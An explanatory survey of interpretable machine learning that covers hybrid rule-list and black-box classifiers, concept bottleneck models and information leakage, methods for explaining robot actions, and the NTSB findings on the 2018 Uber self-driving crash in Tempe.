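Suppose the lender uses five rules and sets λ to 0.001. The gated classifier scores 0.101 + 0.005 + 0.3β, and the black box alone scores 0.09 + β. The gated classifier is better if β exceeds about 0.023, meaning the lender would accept more than about 2.3 percentage points of extra error to go from a fully opaque classifier to a fully readable one.

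### Partial substitutes and companion rules

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares the gated design to a hospital where a nurse or junior doctor diagnoses patients with textbook symptoms and several experts are called in only for unusual cases. The method starts with a black box alone and searches for rules to take over some of its cases. It adds and removes rules at random, keeping mostly the changes that improve the objective. One model for heart disease had two rules that predicted the disease and a third that predicted no disease in patients over 40 whose chest pain was not of type 4. Patients who matched none of the three rules went to the black box.

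In *Hybrid Predictive Model*, Wang and Lin (2019) extended the method to linear models. They point out that training needs only the black box's predictions and the correct answers, so a company can add rules to a model it has bought without learning how that model works.

Wang's method fixes the division of cases during training, whereas *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) lets the user choose it. Its companion rule list puts the most accurate rules first, and the user decides how far down the list to go before switching to the black box. In the paper's credit example, the first rule covers 40% of customers and lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. The first two rules together cover 70% and lower it by 0.3 points, while the full list covers everyone and lowers it by 2.8 points.

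Because nobody knows in advance where users will stop, training maximises the average accuracy over all transparency ratios, minus a penalty α for each of the M rules:

Σ_m ½(A_m + A_{m−1})(T_m − T_{m−1}) − αM

Here T_m is the transparency ratio with the first m rules, and A_m is the accuracy of the whole classifier at that ratio. In the credit example, the average loss is 0.58 points, and four fifths of it comes from the last 30% of customers.

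A rule list that Pan and colleagues trained on survey data about juvenile delinquency shows the same pattern. The first rule covered 83.7% of the children and matched the black box's accuracy of 93.3%. The fourth covered 2.6% and was right 52.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the black box.

Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and a more accurate black box. About 80% accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms. At 5%, about another fifth switched to the black box, but at least 30% still preferred the rule when it was 25% less accurate. The participants had nothing at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank or hospital. But they disagreed widely, which supports letting users choose.

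### HybridCORELS

Both of these methods search at random, which makes the transparency ratio hard to control. Ferry and colleagues trained companion rule lists on COMPAS, a dataset of Florida records showing who reoffended. In half of the runs, a user who wanted a ratio of at least 0.5 would have had to accept one of about 0.75.

HybridCORELS builds on CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list from a fixed set of candidate rules. CORELS extends lists one rule at a time and abandons any partial list that can't lead to a better result than the best list so far. HybridCORELS adds a minimum transparency ratio that every accepted list must meet on the training data.

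Either part can be trained first. Wang and Pan train the black box first, so the rules can take over cases that it gets wrong. If the rules are trained first, the black box can specialise in the cases the rules don't cover. To keep it from overfitting when few such cases remain, Ferry and colleagues still train it on all the data but give each uncovered case e^α times the weight of the others (about 2.7 times when α = 1). Specialisation raised the black box's accuracy on the uncovered cases by up to 2.27 percentage points, although too much of it could cause overfitting.

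Ferry and colleagues also derived a bound on how often training produces a bad classifier. Suppose that some classifier of this kind would make no errors, that the right region Ω is known, and that m of the M training examples fall inside it. If there are |H_s| possible transparent models and |H_c| possible black boxes, the chance of ending up with a true error rate above ε is at most

|H_s| × e^(−εm) + |H_c| × e^(−ε(M − m))

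A larger family of models has more members that could fit the training data by luck, so the black box needs more examples than the rules do. Averaging over the possible values of m gives a bound that depends on the transparency ratio. The bound is lowest at some ratio between 0 and 1, which Ferry and colleagues call the "sweet spot". This ratio rises as the training set grows and falls as the black box becomes more complex.

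The bound is loose because it adds up the failure chances of all the possible models as if no two could fail on the same data. The proof also assumes failure whenever one part of the classifier receives no training examples. At a transparency ratio of 0, the bound therefore exceeds 1 and gives no information, even though an ordinary black box may work well. The same happens at a ratio of 1, so the proof's assumptions partly cause the dip in between. Ferry and colleagues advise finding the best ratio by experiment.

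In experiments, HybridCORELS reached a ratio of about 0.7 with no loss of accuracy on two sets of US census data, on income and employment. One employment classifier used four rules to decide 73% of cases and had an overall accuracy of 73.7%. On COMPAS, when the rules were trained first, the gated classifier did better on new cases at some ratios than the black box alone. In one example, three rules decided 42.7% of cases, and the overall accuracy was 68.1%. The rules predicted no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with either no prior crimes or one to three, and reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five.

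### Several small trees before the black box

The cases that the rules do not decide may still have structure that a person could follow. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) therefore place several small decision trees before the black box. Each branch ends in either a prediction or a deferral. Deferred cases go to the next tree, and the black box receives only those that the last tree defers.

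A second tree can help even when making the first one bigger would not. If the first tree is already the best one under the training objective, any extra questions that match the black box's accuracy add more complexity than the reduction in deferrals justifies. But a single question in a second tree applies to the deferred cases from every branch of the first.

Later stages have few cases to learn from. Heile and colleagues found that a black box's error rate on new deferred cases could be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the cases it kept. Their remedy is to include the other cases in training, with the weight

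(1 − μ) × (1 + distance)^(−γ)

where distance is how much a case would have to change before the trees deferred it. Deferred cases have a weight of 1, and the settings μ and γ control how much less the others count.

They compared the method with XGBoost, a widely used classifier that adds up the outputs of many trees. These are the test accuracies on four of their datasets, with XGBoost also serving as the black box behind the defer trees:

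| Dataset | Single small tree | Defer trees, at most 25% left to black box | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heloc (home-equity credit) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Rl | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the California dataset, the defer trees closed the whole gap while leaving at most a quarter of cases to the black box. With the same limit on the Rl dataset, they closed only about half the gap. To come within 2% of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, the trees had to defer about 40% of cases.

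The readable decisions also take few questions. Even with up to half the cases deferred, no dataset needed more than 7.5 questions per case on average to come that close to XGBoost. However, a decision from the second tree has a longer explanation than one from the first, because it includes the answers that led the first tree to defer.

### Who gets the readable decisions

None of the three COMPAS rules above covers defendants under 24, so the random forest classifies all of them, whatever their record. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) studied how often gated classifiers treat groups differently in this way in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*.

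They define a group's coverage as the share of its members whose cases the transparent part decides, and the disparity as the highest coverage minus the lowest. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to two groups of 500, and the rules decide 450 cases in the first group and 250 in the second. The transparency ratio is still 0.7, but coverage is 90% in the first group and 50% in the second, so the disparity is 0.4.

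Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested Wang's rule sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on COMPAS and the two kinds of census data. For each setting, they retrained the classifier on 1,000 random resamples of the training data and kept the retrained classifiers that were nearly as accurate as a reference model. In several settings, the disparity in coverage between groups came close to 1, meaning that almost everyone in one group received a readable decision and almost nobody in another did. With Wang's rule sets on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had lower coverage than the other racial groups.

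Disparities were usually largest at transparency ratios between 0.25 and 0.75, partly because ratios near 0 or 1 limit how much coverage can differ between groups. For example, if two groups are the same size and the rules decide 95% of all cases, the groups' coverage can't differ by more than 10 percentage points.

The retrained versions also disagreed about individuals. If the transparent part decides a person's case in a share p of the nearly equally accurate versions, the paper measures arbitrariness as

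1 − 2 × |p − ½|

This score is 0 if all the versions agree and 1 if they split evenly. Someone covered by 60% of the versions scores 0.8. Many people had high scores at intermediate transparency ratios, so whether they got a readable decision depended largely on which training examples the sample included.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues then changed HybridCORELS to reject any rule list whose disparity exceeded a chosen limit. A limit of 0.05 greatly reduced disparities on new data, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It often also made the predictions themselves fairer. In one COMPAS test, the classifier correctly predicted reoffending at different rates for men and women, and tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 reduced that gap from about 0.25 to 0.18.

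The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness, which is understandable, because it fixes how many people in each group the rules cover but not which ones. It also doesn't constrain what the rules predict. In the three-rule COMPAS classifier, the only prediction the rules make for people in their mid to late twenties is that they will reoffend.

### Deciding from named concepts

Rules need meaningful inputs, such as age or income, so they are hard to apply directly to a photograph or a page of text. Suppose the lender's applicants send scanned bank statements instead of filling in a form. A neural network could read the statements and score three concepts from 0 to 1: high income, low debt and long employment. The loan rule could then use these scores to make a decision. Koh and colleagues introduced this serial design in 2020 as the concept bottleneck model. Robots that combine opaque perception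 with written decision rules have a similar structure.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes it as two functions, a concept encoder g and a label predictor f:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Each training example comes with its correct label and the correct value of each concept, and training penalises mistakes about both. Designers can train the two functions together, train the encoder first, or train them separately, in which case the predictor learns from the correct concept values.

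The transparency ratio doesn't apply to this design, because every case goes through the same two steps. Nobody can follow how the network arrives at the concepts, and the step from concepts to verdict is readable only if the predictor is simple, like the loan rule. Espinosa Zarlenga's general definition also allows a second neural network as the predictor.

The main practical advantage is that people can correct the concepts. If the network gives "low debt" a score of 0.2 and a loan officer sees that the applicant has paid off all their debts, the officer can set the score to 1 and rerun the rule. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that people can also supply concepts as hints. A radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be very hard to express by editing pixels.

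Such corrections also test the explanation. If accuracy rises as experts fill in more of the correct concepts, the model is probably using them as the experts would. If nothing changes, the model is not using them. This test resembles experiments that change a value inside an ordinary network, except that here the designer has named the value in advance.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

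A concept score can contain information about more than the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. The lender's network might give "low debt" a score of 0.95 for applicants from one postcode and 0.85 for applicants from another, even though their debts are the same. Anyone reading the scores would conclude that both groups have low debt, but a predictor trained with the network could learn to treat the two groups differently.

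The usual measure compares the predicted concept with the correct one. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for concept i as

max(0, I(c_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i*, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, I is how much of that uncertainty a concept removes, c_i is the concept's predicted score, and c_i* is its correct value. If knowing an applicant's true debt status removes 30% of the uncertainty about the verdict and the network's score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15. Espinosa Zarlenga also describes leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept contains extra information about another.

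A second test shuffles the concept labels between training examples and retrains the model. The labels are then unrelated to the inputs or the verdicts, so a model that decides only from the labelled concepts should do badly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and a related one, and found strong leakage in a "label-free" design, which doesn't need human concept labels. The design's predictor got information about the classes from the exact values of the concept scores.

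Using many concepts makes the problem worse. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if straight boundaries separate the classes in an image network's internal representation, replacing the concepts with random directions will very probably preserve that separation once the number of concepts is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore no evidence that their names mean anything. To address this, the paper arranges the concepts in a hierarchy so that each decision uses only a few, which makes it harder for random concepts to succeed.

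Low leakage doesn't prove that a classifier predicts the label from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage to the label in four designs, with a single run of each. Leakage was 0.052 for the standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a version that represents each concept with several numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

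The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the predictor sees it, so that 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc restriction. Rounding removes the extra decimal places but doesn't ensure that the network used the right evidence for the concept. It can also reduce accuracy, because unrounded scores often leak information that the designers forgot to include as a concept.

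Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is beneficial. If the designers of an animal classifier leave out "scales", it can't reliably recognise reptiles from the remaining concepts unless some information about scales leaks through with them. Complete lists of concepts are rare because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every useful concept. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to also predict well when people have supplied all the concepts, and reports that such a model can remain accurate and correctable despite the leakage.

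The argument is convincing if the aim is a classifier that experts can improve, but weaker if the aim is to give reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga says that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when concepts are missing, but if the loan rule uses only three concepts, those concepts fully account for its verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. If the decimals of the three scores also encode the postcode, an applicant who receives those scores as reasons hasn't been given a full explanation.

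### Concept bottlenecks in language models

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* notes that concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that the concepts don't cover. One response is to add a second, unlabelled channel and train the model to remove information about the named concepts from it. The classifier then has to get that information from the concepts themselves, but the unlabelled channel remains opaque.

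Writing concept labels for text by hand is slow, so researchers now often use a language model instead. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, in which GPT-4 finds the concepts without human labels. The paper's own hate speech classifier uses plain adjectives as concepts. A language model can label a post with the adjectives that fit it, and a human moderator can easily check those labels. The explanation is easy to read, but its terms come from another opaque model.

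Newer designs put the concepts inside the language model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns concepts at several layers, whereas many earlier methods used a fixed list or a single stage near the output. Learned concepts have to be named afterwards, which brings back the guesswork involved in naming the features of sparse autoencoders.

The largest of these models is Steerling. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), it has more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier designs, and its developers hope to reach millions. That is too many for anyone to read through, so an explanation has to pick out the few that mattered most for a particular output. The result about random concepts in image classifiers also suggests that a model with so many concepts could perform well even if many of their names were wrong. Only tests that change individual concepts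 and observe the output can show whether the names are right.

*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, like the way a model divides text into tokens, rather than only looking for them after training. It acknowledges that research on language models has only recently begun to do this.

### Does transparency cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and similar institutions should use fully transparent models where they can. A hybrid system is worth building only if transparent models are less accurate, and Rudin calls it a myth that they necessarily are. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures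 in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. This argument applies to surrogates of a whole model, but not to every explanation of a single decision. For example, a proof that high income and low debt guarantee a particular approval can be correct without describing the rest of the model.

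Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole. COMPAS is a trade secret and depends on more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks entered each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. The CORELS algorithm found a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

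This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS. It is less relevant to whether complex models are more accurate because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it. The stronger evidence is Rudin's report that standard machine learning methods and transparent ones predict reoffending about equally well.

Other researchers are less optimistic about transparent models. Wang and Lin say these models sometimes perform as well as black boxes but more often perform worse on complicated tasks. Ferry and colleagues accept that people long assumed a trade-off between accuracy and transparency without measuring it, but argue that gated classifiers make it measurable, since researchers can plot accuracy against the transparency ratio.

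Rudin's later paper *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) still finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but says that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for very small models. The paper on multistage defer trees, which Rudin co-wrote, reports that an accuracy gap remains on some data. Single trees tend to match black boxes when the outcome is noisy, because a complex model then has little fine detail to exploit. Across the 17 datasets in the paper's main comparison, a single small tree was ahead of XGBoost on one, less than 1 percentage point behind on five, and more than 2 points behind on another six.

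There is also a general reason to expect transparent models to do well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that many different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on a task. The more of them there are, the better the chance that one is simple. Finding a simple one can take a lot of computation, which may be why people assume that none exists.

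Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are. The weaker rule seems better suited to evidence that varies so much between datasets. On the home-equity credit data, a lender would have to disclose that its black box was right in 71.2% of cases and a small tree in 70.5%. It would then have to justify giving up readable reasons to gain 0.6 percentage points of accuracy (calculated before rounding).

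## Should a robot's action be explained by watching it or by reading its plans and logs?

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer to one input, a robot takes a long series of actions, and the reason for any one of them may lie much earlier. Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine twenty minutes late because it took the long corridor. It took that route because its map listed the lift as out of service when it set off, so nothing its sensors detected in the corridor would explain the delay.

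The robot's actions also change its later inputs. Once it turns into the long corridor, its cameras show that corridor, and every later decision depends on the new view. To find out whether the turn mattered, an engineer has to change the turn and run the rest of the trip, usually in a simulator. Editing one input and checking one output, as with the loan classifier, isn't enough. Other causes may lie in the robot's goal, such as a deadline, or in its surroundings, such as a crowd by the lift.

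An outside explainer watches the robot's trips or reruns them with changes, while an inside explainer reads the goals, plans and records that the robot's software kept.

### Replacing decisions with a default action

Researchers often use reinforcement learning to train a robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) suspected that most of such a policy's decisions have little effect. Their method, which needs only black-box access, looks for the decisions that matter by replacing some with a simple default action, such as repeating the previous action, and checking whether the agent still succeeds.

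The user first defines success, for example as earning at least a certain reward. The program then runs the agent many times. When a run first reaches a state, the program randomly selects either the agent's own action or the default action, and it uses the same selection if the run returns to that state. This produces a set of successful and failed runs, each with different decisions replaced.

The scores come from software testing, where engineers search for a faulty line of code by comparing the lines that ran in failed and successful tests. Applied to a policy, one of the standard formulas is

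score = f / √(F × D)

Here D is the number of runs that used the default action in a given state, F is the number of failed runs that visited the state, and f is the number of runs that did both. Suppose 40 runs reach a corner, and the program uses the default action there in 20 of them. If 18 of those 20 fail and only 6 of the others do, the corner scores 18/√(24 × 20), or 0.82. On a straight stretch of corridor, the figures might be 11 and 10 failures, for a score of 0.54. The decision at the corner matters more. (The paper's notation puts the policy's own action where D has the default action. Read literally, that would give the highest scores to the least important decisions.)

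Nobody knows the true ranking of states, so Pouget and colleagues tested theirs indirectly. They built pruned policies, which keep the original action in the top-ranked states and use the default action everywhere else. They then measured how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90% of its reward.

| Task | States that kept the original action | Steps on which the agent used it |
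|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 31% | 22% |
| MiniGrid (finding a gap in a wall) | 49% | 76% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 99% |

With a random ranking, CartPole needed 65% of states and Breakout needed all of them, so the scores are informative. But the last column shows that pruning sometimes simplifies very little. In StarGunner, the agent spent nearly every step in the 40% of states that kept the original action. The results are also slightly optimistic because they use whichever of four scoring formulas did best at each point.

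In 6 of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy recovered 90% of the reward. These games have so many possible screens that the test runs covered only some of them, even after the researchers shrank and simplified the images. States that no run visited get the lowest score by default, so a rare emergency that never came up in testing would rank as unimportant.

The rankings look sensible where the method works. In CartPole, decisions mattered most when the pole was close to falling, and in MiniGrid they mattered most where the agent had to turn. Pouget and colleagues didn't test whether the rankings help people. A ranking also doesn't show why the policy chose a particular action. In MiniGrid, an engineer could use it to find the corner where decisions mattered, but not to learn what the policy responded to there. A follow-up, *Causal policy ranking* (2021), replaces the software-testing scores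 with an estimate of each decision's causal effect, but still addresses the question of which decisions mattered.

*Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (Gyevnar, 2024) describes CEMA, a system that comes closer to explaining a particular choice. CEMA rolls a scene back to a point before the action, simulates many ways events could have continued, and ranks features of the scene by how closely they correlate with the action. In one example, another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When the passenger asks why, the answer is that changing lanes was faster because the vehicle in front was slower.

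In a study with 200 people, participants rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly for correctness and relevance as explanations written by other people. But the method depends on a model of how other road users behave, and if that model is wrong, the simulations may point to the wrong cause.

### Learning when a vehicle changes behaviour

Another outside approach is to train a surrogate model. For *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023), Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues worked with SeeByte, whose software controls unmanned boats and underwater vehicles. The software switches a vehicle between six behaviours: waiting, travelling, surveying, holding position, travelling on a revised plan and avoiding an obstacle. It follows fixed rules, but developers keep changing them, so someone would have to update hand-written explanations each time.

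The researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the vehicle's current behaviour from five pieces of status information, including its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. The tree only explains the vehicle's behaviour, unlike a tree that engineers extract from a policy and then use for control. SHAP identifies which status information contributed most to the tree's prediction, and a template turns the result into a sentence.

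The tree learned from 5,056 records of ten simulated missions, and it predicted the behaviour correctly about 90% of the time. In a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, it was right in 99% of 1,331 records. The simulations had covered the same river, and the trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others, so this result doesn't show that the tree works well in new conditions.

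In one simulated mission, the generated explanation described a vehicle as travelling when it had already begun its survey. In others, the vehicle found an obstacle but continued with its objective, which the tree failed to detect. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the software used an internal state that wasn't among the tree's five inputs. If so, more missions of the same kind wouldn't correct these mistakes.

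The tree is an outside explanation of the component that chooses behaviours, but someone watching the vehicle from the riverbank couldn't have built it, because the tree's five inputs are messages from inside the vehicle's software.

### An expert's running commentary

A person, rather than a learning algorithm, can supply the model. In *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), an expert watched recordings of underwater missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers arranged these explanations into a tree of possible reasons for each behaviour. When an operator asks a question in a chat window, a program compares the tree with the information it has about the mission and lists the likely reasons, each marked as high, medium or low confidence.

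For example, an operator might ask why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. It could be surfacing for a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth of 5 metres, and at first the program gives both reasons with medium confidence. Once the vehicle reaches its survey area, the program gives the need for a GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence. Listing alternatives suits underwater vehicles because operators can't see them and communication is unreliable.

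The researchers tested how much to include in an explanation with 21 people who worked with underwater vehicles. Each group of seven watched the same three recorded missions with a different style of explanation. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the explanations had increased their understanding, and completed a questionnaire about trust.

| Style | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing | Trust |
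|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72.0% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.05 | 5.57 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68.4% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored highest on both ratings of understanding. Their differences from the other two styles were statistically significant for understanding but not for trust. Experts already know what a GPS fix is for, so the extra detail may only have slowed them down. Giving a single reason was a particular handicap in the second mission, where the most likely reason changed between the first and second answers.

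These ratings measure whether people felt the explanations had helped, not whether they could then predict what a vehicle would do. The study also didn't check the expert's reasons against the software. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues present the method as having the advantage of working with any software, but it can do so only because it doesn't involve examining the software. If a developer changed the rule for surfacing, the chat window would still show the old reason.

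### Tracing an action to a goal and a belief

Some agents store their reasons explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent works from beliefs (stored statements about the world), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes such a robot in terms of the possible states of the world, its current beliefs, its goals and a library of plan templates. If the software also logs past beliefs, goals and actions, a program can later select the ones behind a particular action, as *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) explains. A belief can be false and still be the reason for an action. For example, a robot may avoid a working lift because it has a stored belief that the lift is broken.

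*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) illustrates the tracing with an agent whose goal is to get coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has better coffee, but only when Ann is there, and a shop sells good coffee. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

When someone asks why the agent fetched its own card, a program starts from that action and works up through the tree of plans and goals. It finds six factors:

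- **Goal:** get kitchen coffee.
- **Beliefs:** the agent has its own card, a staff card is available, and Ann is not in the office.
- **Preferences:** the agent's own card over a colleague's, and kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation includes only two factors, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The program leaves out the other factors because they apply equally to both choices. Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanations had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer as they grew.

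The goals and beliefs in these explanations should have high mechanism fidelity, because the agent used the same conditions to choose its plan. The preferences are less reliable, because the basic method infers them from the choice itself rather than reading them from a record. For example, if the agent could have got shop coffee but didn't, the inference is that it valued shop coffee less. The method would produce the same explanation for an agent that picked at random between the available plans. Winikoff notes that developers can add values to the tree to explain more precisely why one option was better.

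Winikoff also tested the explanations on people, using scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Among the 104 participants included in the analysis, those who read contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more on a five-point scale than those who read full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

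A contrastive explanation can also leave out what the reader wanted to know. In one scenario, the explanation compared turning a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. It therefore omitted that the pancake was ready to turn, and participants preferred the full explanation. Letting people specify the alternative they want compared would avoid this.

### Asking the planner for the other plan

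A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns the question "why A rather than B?" into a constraint that forces the planner to include B. The user can then compare the new plan with the original. The method covers seven types of question, including why the robot performs one action before another and why it acts at a particular time.

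Suppose the hospital robot charges its battery before delivering medicine, and a nurse asks why it doesn't deliver first. The planner searches again, this time requiring delivery to come before charging. The battery is too low for the robot to climb a ramp, so the new plan uses a slower route.

| | Original plan | Plan with delivery first |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Charge, then deliver by the ramp | Deliver by the slower route, then charge |
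| Medicine arrives after | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Whole job takes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |

The robot charges first because its planner minimises the time for the whole job. The comparison also gives the nurse grounds to object, since the medicine would arrive sooner under the other plan. The planner worked correctly, but its designers may have given it the wrong objective.

Comparing costs doesn't always reveal why a planner chose A over B, because the planner may never have considered B. Brandão, Canal and colleagues show this in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, using planners that work out how a robot should move its body and arms. In one simulation, a robot had to grasp a handle, and a hypothetical user asked why it didn't approach from the front. The user's sketched path would have made the robot hit an object behind it. The program found a similar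 path that was possible, then reported that the original path had a lower cost.

In another simulation, a user expected the robot to pass to the left of a table on its way to a shelf. The robot took a different route because its planner stopped searching after 10 seconds, which a developer could easily fix. When the researchers ran the planner again with more time, it found a path close to the one the user expected, and the program reported that a 30-second limit would have been enough.

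How much explanation a person needs depends on what they already believe. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat explanation as a way to reconcile a person's model of the robot with the robot's own model. If the nurse wrongly thinks the robot has a full battery, correcting that one belief may be enough. They warn that designers could use the same techniques to deceive people, because a system that models a person's beliefs can also choose statements that mislead them.

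### What the cameras and logs showed in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in emergencies. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had video from the car and the software's records. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

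| Seconds before impact | Software's records | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser sensor) detects an "other" object, not moving | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", not moving | |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", travelling along the next lane | |
| About 2 | | Pedestrian becomes visible |
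| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; software delays braking | |
| About 1 | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | Operator takes the steering wheel | |

The car's records show that it detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before she appeared on camera. Someone with only the video might conclude that it detected her too late. The records also show that the car slowed from 44.7 to 43.8 mph shortly before the emergency began because its planned route included a right turn. Without the records, this slowing could be mistaken for a reaction to the pedestrian.

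The changing labels disrupted the software's predictions of movement, which normally combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept discarding evidence that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

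The braking delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, so in an emergency the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If a crash was still avoidable after that, the car could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. If it wasn't, the software only sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the collision. The car was still travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

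To work all this out, the NTSB needed Uber's description of what the software did when a label changed, as well as the timeline of labels. Neither source shows what in the sensor data led the software to label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

Uber also used the recorded data in an experiment. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This combines inside and outside explanation, because a record from inside the system was the input to a test of its behaviour. However, the new version kept an object's history when its label changed, no longer delayed braking, and included other changes, so the rerun doesn't show how much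 each change contributed, as testing them one at a time would have.

Volvo separately simulated its own emergency braking system, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. In 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the simulated system avoided the collision 17 times and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph the other three times. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

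Video was the better evidence about the operator. It showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction during the last 19 minutes. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The software's records explain why the car didn't stop, but they don't cover the human decisions that also led to the crash.

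### A flight recorder for robots

Uber's car kept detailed records because it was a test vehicle. Its standard Volvo control modules stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. That data confirmed details such as speed where it overlapped with Uber's records, but the modules had no part in labelling the pedestrian.

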